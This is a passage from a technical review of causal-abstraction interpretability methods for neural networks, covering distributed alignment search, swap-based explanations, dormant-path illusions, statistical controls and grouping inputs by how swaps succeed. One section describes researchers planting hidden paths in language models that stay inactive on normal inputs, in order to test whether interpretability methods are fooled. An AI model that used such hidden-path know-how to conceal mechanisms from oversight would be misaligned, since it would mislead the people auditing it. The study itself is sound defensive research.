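The slices can also be used to trace a rating to particular words. One reviewer complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta, and the proxy rates the review neutral. Wu and colleagues applied integrated gradients, counting only the influence that passed through each slice. Food and service pushed the rating towards positive (+1.11 and +1.16), while noise and ambiance pushed against it (−0.98 and −0.24). "Loud" had the strongest negative influence through the noise slice, and "friendly" and "waiter" were among the strongest positive influences through the service slice. But "delicious" also counted towards service, even though it describes the food. The slices are therefore not fully separate, and swapping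 the service slice could also change some of the proxy's information about the food.

### CAuSE: explanations in sentences

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses swaps to train a system that explains a classifier's decisions in writing. The classifiers take an image and a text together. In each one, an encoder turns the input into a vector, and a head turns the vector into a label.

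CAuSE feeds the encoder's vector to GPT-2, which writes an explanation. A further component converts GPT-2's word scores back into a vector, and a copy of the classifier's head predicts a label from it. The loss has four parts:

- GPT-2 should produce explanations like the ones in the training data.
- The copied head should predict the same label as the original head.
- The two heads should have similar weights.
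- The two heads should still agree after the same swap in both, which at each step involves a random 20% of their neurons.

Unlike the other uses of swaps, this one takes its target from the original head. The neurons have no names, and no readable algorithm defines what a swap should do.

The researchers tested CAuSE with four classifiers on three datasets. The classifiers judge whether a meme is offensive in Hateful Memes, judge whether an image entails a sentence in e-SNLI-VE, and answer questions about images in VQA-X. People wrote the training explanations for e-SNLI-VE and VQA-X. GPT-4o wrote those for Hateful Memes, and the researchers checked and edited them.

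In their main test, they alter the encoder's vector until the classifier changes its label, then check whether the explainer's label changes with it. The score combines this agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer produces a usable label. The table gives scores out of 100, with those in brackets for a version trained without the swaps or weight matching.

| Classifier | Hateful Memes | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X |
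|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 53 (11) | 76 (41) | 60 (59) |
| VisualBERT | 52 (41) | 64 (69) | 40 (10) |
| FLAVA | 25 (45) | 69 (68) | 45 (29) |
| Qwen-VL | 66 (66) | 81 (70) | 29 (8) |

CAuSE does better in ten of the twelve cases, sometimes by a wide margin, but several of its scores are still low. The test also checks only the label, so an explainer could get every label right and still give the wrong reasons.

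In one example, Qwen-VL answered yes when asked whether a storm was going on in a picture, and CAuSE gave the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this reveals a shortcut in the classifier. It may, but the explanation alone is weak evidence. Showing the classifier a colour version of the picture would be a much better test. In another case, CAuSE correctly reported that VisualBERT had labelled an antisemitic meme offensive, but explained that the meme promoted stereotypes about Muslims. For a picture of a juggler, it described a man jumping over a hurdle. When VisualBERT's prediction was nearly evenly split on whether a dog was chasing a squirrel, the explanation was incoherent.

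Two people rated 150 explanations of Qwen-VL's decisions on a scale where 2 is "fair" and 3 is "good". CAuSE averaged 2.49 for how well the explanation justified the decision and 2.79 for fluency. A version trained only to imitate the example explanations averaged 2.29 for justification and 3.09 for fluency.

### The original or its imitator?

Training makes a proxy represent service in a particular place, so we can't infer from the proxy whether the original classifier represents service in any one place, or at all. The proxy only predicts the original's behaviour, for example that it would have given five stars if the waiter had been friendly. That may be all a restaurant owner wants to know, but it doesn't explain how the original reached its answer.

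Wu and colleagues propose deploying the proxy instead of the original network. Proxies with slices classify reviews about as well as the networks they imitate. On macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, BERT scored 0.70 and its proxy 0.69, while GPT-2 scored 0.65 and its proxy 0.68. The proxies also explain their own decisions better than the original's. For BERT, the error is 0.38 when the proxy explains itself and 0.45 when it explains the original. This is a good solution for someone building a new system, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the old classifier made a decision last year, because two networks with the same overall score can classify an individual case differently.

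Bandyopadhyay and colleagues instead argue that their explainer is a causal abstraction of the original classifier. Their proof relies on GPT-2 and the component after it returning the encoder's vector unchanged, so that the two heads receive the same input. In practice this is at best approximately true. For CLIP+MFB on VQA-X, the explainer's labels matched the classifier's with an F1 score of only 75 out of 100, even on ordinary inputs. The proof also covers only vectors and labels, so it doesn't establish that the words after "because" are true.

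### Vision, medicine and deployed systems

Swaps work in vision models much as they do in language models. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) used a form of DAS to test whether vision transformers store an object's colour separately from its shape. If they do, replacing the stored colour of one of two identical objects with another object's colour should change the model's judgement from "same" to "different".

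In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used swaps to study the tendency of image classifiers to rely on backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, water birds usually appear against water. For each image, they made a second version without the misleading cue. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the second version. If removing the cue from the image lowers the classifier's score for its chosen label by 4 points, and the swap lowers it by 3, the swap has undone 75% of the cue's effect.

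Early in the network, swaps undid most of the effect. In 86% to 93% of cases they stopped working at some later layer, typically about 60% of the way through, by which point the cue's influence had spread beyond its original location. Wang and Lu used this finding to train a module that replaces the activations before that point. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 76% to 94% on Waterbirds and from 48% to 77% on UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars. However, the module must be given the cue's location, and Wang and Lu don't propose an algorithm with named variables, so their study shows where a cue matters but not how the classifier reaches its decision.

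*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) treats the network as a black box and looks for small sets of pixels that are enough to produce its label. These explanations are therefore different from those based on causal abstraction, although both are called causal.

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) trained a network to predict blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their causal model is a simplified version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for some preclinical tests of insulin treatments. The causal model has 13 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver, and the network has a module for each.

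Interchange intervention training gave lower average errors than ordinary training at all four times tested, from 30 minutes to two hours. But the ranges of results overlapped, and the sample was too small for a statistical test. The loss for each variable also showed which parts of the simulator the network had learned less well, mainly the glucose in the blood and tissues. With the full simulator as the causal model, the network was less accurate than the best published models, although those were tested on different patients.

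All the patients in this study were simulated. To make the method work, the researchers had also removed some of the simulator's feedback loops, which matter in real glucose regulation. Esponera and Cinà warn that the training will impose a causal model on a network whether the model is right or wrong. A high IIA after such training shows that the network follows the researcher's model of the body, but that model could still be wrong about the patient.

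They also wrote in 2025 that applications of causal abstraction to real-world problems remained limited. Wu et al. and Bandyopadhyay et al. intend their methods for deployed classifiers but tested them on research datasets. There seems to be no published case of anyone using this approach to explain the decisions of a system in everyday use.

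## Checking that a finding is not an artefact

In a large model, DAS adjusts millions of its own parameters to produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. With so much freedom, the search can create an effect that has little to do with how the network works. The price study includes most of the checks that a careful researcher would run to rule this out.

### Chance levels and random rotations

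The easiest check is to calculate the score a useless location would get. In the price study, this baseline was about 0.60 for the mid-point and the bracket but 0.50 for the boundary checks, because the tests differed in how often a swap should change the answer.

To make such scores comparable, Wu and colleagues coloured their heat maps on a scale where 0 is the score of a random rotation and 1 is Alpaca's accuracy on the task (0.85). On that scale, the mid-point's best IIA of 0.70 becomes 0.40, and the 0.86 for both boundaries becomes 1.03. The two successful algorithms scored close to zero except at a few layers and tokens, whereas the two unsuccessful ones scored above zero everywhere. The search also included the token just before the price, where any boundary check it found would be an artefact because Alpaca hasn't yet processed the price.

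A random rotation tests whether the learned directions matter or whether swapping any subspace at that location would work as well. At layer 10, just after the price, replacing the learned rotation with a random one cut the IIA for both boundaries from 0.83 to 0.53. But the random rotation was not trained to produce the right answers, so this comparison can't show how much of the 0.83 comes from the training itself.

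### Searching a network that knows nothing

To measure that, Wu and colleagues ran the same search on the first layer of a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, which has the same architecture as Alpaca but gets almost no questions right. The IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token. The top score was only three percentage points above the 66% that would come from always giving the most common answer. The search had found directions that made the network output "yes" or "no" but did not distinguish between the two.

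The search could also find directions that made the random network output "dog" or "give", the words in CausalGym's control tasks. These tasks check whether a method can force almost any output, as DAS largely could in CausalGym. But this result comes from the random network, so it doesn't show how easily the search could have made Alpaca output those words.

The two networks differed most clearly on unseen inputs and wordings. The IIA of the random network's subspaces fell to 0 on every one of these tests, and also when the researchers applied them to a second random network. Alpaca's subspaces kept an IIA of at least 0.83, and the pattern of their scores across layers and tokens stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. Transfer tests can also expose a problem in a trained network, as Kumon and Yanaka's tests did for the DAS directions for grammar.

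A subspace that transfers well may still encode more than its variable. Swapping the check on the lower limit shouldn't affect the check on the upper limit, so if the base price is too high, the answer should stay "no" regardless of the source input. An ordinary IIA test includes pairs like this, but a test that uses only yes-or-no answers wouldn't reveal whether the swap also changed Alpaca's representation of the price. RAVEL's Iso score measures such side effects for facts about cities, but only for the attributes included in the benchmark.

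### Waking a dormant path

A swap can pass all these checks and still work for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The output depends on x only through h₃. The first unit also holds x, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second unit is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

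Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5.

| What we swap | h₁, h₂, h₃ after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base's coordinate along it is 0.71 and the source's is 3.54, so the swap adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The difference between these coordinates comes entirely from h₁, but the swap puts half of the change into h₂, which has a weight of 2. So the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃.

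This works for any two numbers, so the direction would have perfect IIA and transfer to inputs outside the training set. But h₃ still holds 1, and the network never uses h₂ when it runs normally.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Each layer's hidden vector has 3,072 numbers, which the weights that follow reduce to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector have no effect on the layer's output. The researchers split a learned direction into a part that lies in these dimensions and a part that affects the output, then swapped only along the second part. If the swap's effect disappears, the first part was playing the role of h₁.

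In their task, the model completes sentences that mention two people and then describe one of them giving something away. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives some milk to someone, the next word should be "Mary". They used DAS to learn two directions for the order of the names, one in the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found this MLP unimportant for the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, where more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

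| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the ignored part, and swapping the whole MLP vector didn't help at all. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect. (No direction in the residual stream is ignored by everything downstream, so there the researchers removed the part that three important attention heads ignore.)

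They could find an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect is weak evidence of what this MLP has learned. They expect such directions to be common because whenever two components communicate through the residual stream, the MLPs between them also receive the information, even if the network doesn't use what they compute from it. They therefore recommend searching the residual stream, since everything that earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it. The price, calendar and entity-tracking studies mostly did this, so they are less exposed to the problem.

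### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They think the examples reflect how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them.

Their main argument is that the test would also reject the correct direction in the three-unit network. Changing h₁ doesn't affect the output, and neither does raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1, because the effects cancel. The correct direction, that of h₃, lies partly along this combination. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

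The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which gives an output of 5 for both h₃ and the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the outputs are 1.8 and 2.6. The test can't identify the correct direction in this network with or without rescaling, so the example shows a weakness, but not quite the one the reply describes.

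The reply also argues that the GPT-2 result is too weak to count as a finding. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so a researcher would normally conclude from an IIA of about 4% that the MLP doesn't hold the variable. Measuring the change in preference can make a tiny effect look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the swap has removed about half of the preference, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one decision, so three with an effect of 50% each could change the answer.

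A second experiment, on facts, found directions that made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to return the source's answer, and that the experiment doesn't show that it would work for other facts. Testing each direction on other pairs of facts would have settled this.

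The two groups agree on the GPT-2 measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups still disagree about whether a path that ordinary inputs leave inactive belongs to the network's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that rotating the coordinates of the three-unit network makes the misleading direction look like the real one. They answer that attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs in real networks, so explanations should respect the boundaries between them. For someone who wants to explain a particular decision, the position of Makelov and colleagues seems stronger, because a path that was inactive can't have contributed to it.

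### Activations that never occur naturally

The swap along the misleading direction left the hidden units at (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce because h₂ is always 0 without a swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary swaps also create states like this.

Suppose that a network's activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. If the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The researchers prove that some swap will produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measured the effect in language models and found that three methods moved activations away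 from their usual distribution: adding average differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS on the price task.

An unusual activation isn't always a problem. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to an unusually large 5 makes no difference. The unusual activation is harmful when it activates a normally inactive path, or changes the network's behaviour in a way that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim. Activating such a path undermines the claim that the network normally uses a subspace, but not the claim that someone could control the network through that subspace.

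As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. On the price task, the term reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. But it discourages all unusual activations, including harmless ones, so it isn't a test for harmful ones.

### Planting hidden paths

Nobody knows in advance which swaps in a real network work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden paths in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paths were inactive on all the test sentences, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then ran each swap with the paths on and off to see how much of the effect came from the paths.

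DAS relied heavily on the planted paths in the task of choosing between "he" and "she". For three of the four kinds of path, 81% to 100% of its successes got more than half of their effect from the planted path. On subject-verb agreement, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A search that rewards only the right output will evidently use a hidden path if that is easier than the network's own mechanism.

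Rejecting swaps that move the activations too far from natural ones didn't work as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted path tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, at least by two common measures of distance.

Liu and Chen had more success looking at what happens after the swap. Their test keeps each later MLP neuron within its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. A large drop means the swap relied on abnormal activity. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps relied heavily on such activity.

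That is reassuring about how often the problem occurs in practice, but the test misses almost all wrong successes in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% when the planted path pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. The researchers also found suspicious cases in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from the most natural directions. In one such experiment on subject-verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes relied heavily on abnormal activity.

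Changing the training also helped, though this was tested only on GPT-2. On the pronoun task, again with three kinds of path, at least 98.5% of DAS successes had depended mainly on planted paths. Penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance.

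*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. In its simplest demonstration, the activations of a BERT model with random weights appear to track whether film reviews are positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove that result, but a harder problem would remain. Random layers preserve some of the information in the words, so a probe on a random network can do much better than guessing.

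The proposed solution is to run the whole analysis on many randomised networks as well as the real one. If T is the score on the real network and T₁ to T_B are the scores on B randomised ones, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

The paper compared sentiment probes on a trained BERT model with probes on 100 randomised copies of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the randomised copies.

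The same formula works for IIA. With one randomised network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, however large the difference in scores. The random LLaMA therefore illustrates what the search can do by chance, but it isn't a statistical test. Twenty random networks would lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.048. Repeating the search that many times in a model with 7 billion parameters would take a lot of compute, though randomising only some of the layers would avoid building each network from scratch.

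The paper also criticises the habit of reporting IIA as a single number without its uncertainty. The score depends on which pairs the researcher happened to test, and often on the random starting point of the search. In the price study, the headline figures are the best from three runs and many layers and tokens, which tends to push them up. These effects hardly matter for a 40-point lead over a random subspace, but they make a difference such as 0.90 against 0.86 hard to interpret.

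### How many swaps are enough?

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to put guaranteed bounds on IIA. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If a researcher tests n independently drawn swaps, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\big|\text{measured IIA} - \text{true IIA}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The true IIA is the average over all the swaps the researcher could have drawn. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.90 means the true value is between about 0.86 and 0.94. For 80 swaps, the number of pairs in each experiment on characters' beliefs, the margin is 0.15. This margin is wider than necessary if all 80 swaps succeed, because an exact calculation for pass-or-fail results then puts the true IIA above 0.95.

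The formula also assumes that the researcher chose n in advance and tested one location. A researcher who compares 70 locations and reports the best can correct for this by dividing δ by 70, which raises the margin for 1,000 swaps to 0.063. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a bound that holds for every n at once. Replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²) gives such a bound, but raises the margin for 1,000 swaps to 0.095.

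Asiaee therefore also uses a more complicated bound that narrows when the results vary little, as they do when nearly every swap succeeds. One experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a pruned copy as the proposed explanation. The copy kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and each test swapped a random 10% of those units on average. The measured IIA was 0.99. Certifying that the true value was at least 0.90 took 64 samples with the narrower bound and 1,141 with the simpler one.

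When the tests swapped half of the units on average, the best pruned copy of this size scored only 0.69, and none of the pruned copies could be certified at 0.90. A certificate therefore covers only the mixture of swaps that the researcher specified. It also does not rule out dormant paths. The misleading direction in the three-unit network would pass the tests easily, because every swap along it gives the predicted answer.

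## Finding the inputs on which an explanation fails

Many searches end with an IIA well above chance but well below 100%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret a place where 70% of the swaps succeed. The hypothesis might be mostly right or completely misleading.

We can't settle this from the number alone, because very different patterns of failure can produce it. The failures could be spread evenly over the inputs, as they would be if the network were simply noisy. Or the hypothesis could hold for every swap among 84% of the inputs and fail for every swap that involves any of the others, since 0.84 squared is roughly 0.7. In that case, the explanation is excellent for most inputs, and we need a different one for the rest.

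The early entailment studies looked for groups of inputs within which every swap succeeded. Newer methods tolerate a few failures and also use the groups to improve the hypothesis.

### Grouping inputs by their swaps

The method that Li and colleagues propose has four steps.

1. Choose a task that the network does reliably, and drop the inputs it gets wrong.
2. Find a candidate alignment, with DAS or by swapping whole vectors.
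3. Swap between every pair of the remaining inputs, and group inputs whose swaps with one another succeed.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

For the third step, they build the same kind of graph as the early entailment studies, joining two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. If a group of n inputs has m joined pairs, its density is the share of pairs that are joined:

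$$\text{density} = \frac{2m}{n(n-1)}$$

A group needs a density of at least 0.98, so in a group of 100 inputs, up to 99 of the 4,950 pairs may fail. To find a large group, the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn. It keeps adding the input that leaves the density highest, and stops when any addition would push the density below 0.98. The largest of the ten results becomes the first group. The search can then run again on the remaining inputs, and those left at the end form a final group of poorly explained inputs.

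The threshold guarantees an IIA of at least 98% within such a group on the inputs used to build it, so that score is not evidence for the hypothesis. The informative results are the group's size, what its members have in common, and whether new inputs behave the same way. The classifier helps with the last two, and can use either labels that the researchers supply or features from a sparse autoencoder. It also helps explain single decisions, because it can indicate whether the hypothesis handles a new input well.

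### A missing variable in the logic puzzle

Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 a logic puzzle with the rule "(A and B) or C". Each input has six tokens. A is true when the third and fifth tokens differ, B when the first and sixth differ, and C when the second and fourth match.

The researchers began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable is the final answer. As expected, DAS matched it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also found an earlier place, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. A place with no effect would score about 0.53 if A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, so the earlier place carries something relevant.

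Grouping the inputs showed that "A and B" was false in the first group and true in the other. When "A and B" is false, the answer depends only on C, so a place that carries only C can be mistaken for one that carries the answer. Suppose that in the source A and B are true and C is false, so the answer is "true", while in the base all three are false. The crude hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the answer to "true". But the place carries only the value of C, which is false in both inputs, so the answer stays "false".

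Li and colleagues report high scores within each group and low scores between groups. If a place held only C, swaps would succeed 100% of the time within groups and 50% between them. The overall IIA would then be 0.81, close to the measured 0.78.

But the group where "A and B" is false is more informative, because the answer there varies with C. Where "A and B" is true, the answer is always "true", so swaps between those inputs would succeed anywhere in the network.

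### Repeating the steps

The researchers then added "A and B" as a variable to the hypothesis and searched again. DAS found a nearly perfect match for it in layer 7 and a weaker one at an earlier token in layer 5. They grouped the inputs by the results of swaps at the weaker match. A was false for every input in the first group, so they concluded that A was the next missing variable. Starting from the answer alone, they had worked back to an algorithm that combines A and B first and then checks C, rather than the equivalent one that combines "A or C" with "B or C".

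The second round is less convincing than the first. If A is false, "A and B" is false too, so no swap within that group should change anything, and any place would pass. Separate DAS searches for each statement give better support. They located A at the layer 5 place and C at the place from the first round.

Li and colleagues somewhat overstate this result when they describe it as recovering the hypothesis from scratch. The graph shows which inputs belong together, but a person has to notice what they have in common, and that is much easier with labels for A, B and C already at hand. They acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined task and a candidate alignment to start from, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, aim to learn the high-level model from measurements of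 the low-level one, without an expert's hypothesis. Their results assume a low-rank causal graph, roughly one in which all influence passes through a few hidden quantities.

### Ten people filling containers

Li and colleagues also tested the idea that models retrieve entities by position. Each prompt for Gemma-2 2B had ten clauses like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. They took 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and swapped the final token's vector at layer 15 between every pair. The swap succeeded in both directions for only 24% of the pairs.

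The well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one, while questions about the six in between mostly fell outside it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found this pattern by examining the results at each position, whereas the grouping recovered it from the swaps alone. The test is also demanding because the group covers four positions, so most swaps within it should change the answer.

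To check the boundary on new prompts, the researchers trained two classifiers, one using only the clause's position and the other using autoencoder features. Among the prompts that the position classifier assigned to the well-explained group, the IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs succeeded in both directions. For the autoencoder classifier, the figures were 98% and 97%. The model's activations may therefore contain information, beyond the position itself, about when the positional account holds. But a classifier can also raise its score by admitting fewer prompts, so the comparison is fair only if both admit similar numbers.

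### Cities that share a language

In the third experiment, which used RAVEL, Li and colleagues trained multi-task DAS to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. Its IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were joined in the graph. The search found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, while the IIA for the remaining cities was very low. The researchers concluded that the subspace separates a few major languages instead of representing language in general.

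That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so a subspace with no effect would produce the same kind of groups. The experiment does show that the subspace usually fails to carry a language from one city to another, but the overall score had already suggested this. The 2020 entailment study avoided this problem by accepting only cliques that contained both noun relations, and a similar rule here would have rejected both groups.

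### Different algorithms for different inputs

Li and colleagues look for the inputs that one hypothesis fits, whereas Pîslar and colleagues start with several hypotheses and assign each input to one of them. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. They then used DAS to look for each number, the sum of each pair, and the total.

Up to layer 4, each number could be swapped separately, and by layer 11 only the total could. Between those layers, X + Y and Z alone fitted best, but neither was perfect. X + Y probably does better than Y + Z because the model can attend to X when it processes Y, but can't attend to Z, which comes later.

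The scores may be partial because the network has got further with the sum for some inputs than for others, or because it adds the numbers in a different order. A combined causal model represents this by dividing the inputs into groups and using a different algorithm for each. In the researchers' example, the network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and adds all three at once if X is larger.

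Adding all three at once is the trivial algorithm, because its only variable is the answer. It matched the network perfectly at every layer and explains nothing about the steps in between. The researchers therefore measure a combined model's strength by how few inputs it leaves to the trivial algorithm:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

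Strength trades off against faithfulness, measured by IIA. Leaving every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0. Assigning every input to X + Y gives a strength of 1, but many swaps then fail.

To find a good division, the researchers choose a minimum IIA and build a graph for each algorithm, in which a pair that succeeds in only one direction counts as half. In each graph, they add inputs, starting with the best connected, as long as their average IIA stays above the minimum. They assign the largest resulting set to its algorithm and repeat the process with the remaining inputs. In a small example with eight inputs and a minimum of 0.4, the first algorithm covers five inputs with an average of 0.45. The second can't explain any of the other three, so the strength is 5/8, or about 62%.

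At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than any of their component algorithms when the minimum was 0.9 or higher, and the model that combined all the algorithms covered the most. At a minimum of 0.8, single algorithms covered just as many.

The second task has only 64 possible inputs, which are logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". X, Y and the whole expression may each be preceded by "not", and the connecting word is "and" or "or". The next table shows how many inputs the algorithms covered at layer 10 when every swap within a group had to succeed.

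| Variables in the algorithms | Inputs covered |
|---|---|
| Any one of those below, alone | 50% or less |
| X, or whether X has a "not", combined with X after its own "not" | 75% |
| Whether X has a "not", combined with X after both its own "not" and the outer one | 88% |

A place with no effect could also achieve the 75%. Swapping X among the 32 of 64 inputs where it is true should change nothing, which gives 50%. Among the other 32, the value of X after its own "not" is the same in 16, which brings the total to 75%. Only the 88% is higher than this kind of grouping can explain. The addition task is less exposed to the problem because its variables have at least ten possible values.

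A combined model is also tested on fewer input pairs, because the score counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same algorithm. With two groups of equal size, this leaves out about half of all pairs.

### Groups fitted after the fact

Any method that selects for successful swaps will produce groups that score better than the full set of inputs. If 24% of the pairs among 512 inputs were joined at random, we would still expect some groups of seven in which every pair was joined. Li and colleagues' search accepts groups as small as two, so small groups deserve little weight. A large group whose members share an obvious property would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

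Held-out inputs are a better safeguard, because a boundary that only fits accidents in one sample won't work on the next. The strongest test is to fix the classifier, use it to sort new inputs, and run new swaps among them, as in the experiment with ten people and their containers. For the city experiment, Li and colleagues report that a classifier predicted the groups with 90% accuracy. This is a weaker test, because a classifier should be able to predict which cities are English-speaking even if the subspace has no effect.

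Pîslar and colleagues used all 1,000 possible sums and all 64 logical expressions, so there were no new inputs to test. But their groups are lists of inputs rather than rules, and they didn't check whether a rule based on half of the inputs would predict which groups the other half belong to.

Even a boundary that holds up on new inputs may not separate different mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared their groups of inputs with random ones. They first mixed addition problems with questions about what is in a box, and found a single circuit for both in Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit is a set of components and connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit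 for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so a single circuit with a good score can evidently combine two mechanisms.

The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two or three people. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other's examples. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that circuits for a single name-completion task cluster by prompt format.

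Rai and colleagues then grouped examples by which connections mattered most for each, without using the variant labels. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the resulting circuits showed a clear boundary between the variants on held-out examples in four pairs and a weaker one in a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping, so finding a boundary in a single dataset is weak evidence of two mechanisms. For groups based on swaps, repeating the grouping at a place known to have no effect would be a useful control, and it would have exposed the problem with the English and Spanish groups.

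Once a researcher knows where an explanation tends to fail, it makes sense to test more swaps of that kind, but the plain average of the results then underestimates the IIA. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the frequency of that kind of swap in the intended test divided by its frequency in the sample. If a kind of swap that often fails should make up 10% of the test but makes up 37% of the sample, each of its results counts 0.27 times and each of the others 1.43 times. In Asiaee's experiment with pruned copies of a digit network, targeted sampling was more useful for finding failures than for certifying a high score, since it roughly doubled the number of samples needed to certify an IIA of 0.90.

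Held-out inputs also usually come from the same templates as the original ones. Geiger and colleagues raise the possibility that a variable exists only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it. A classifier trained on lists of people filling containers may therefore not recognise where the positional account fails in a news article.

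## What a successful match does and does not prove

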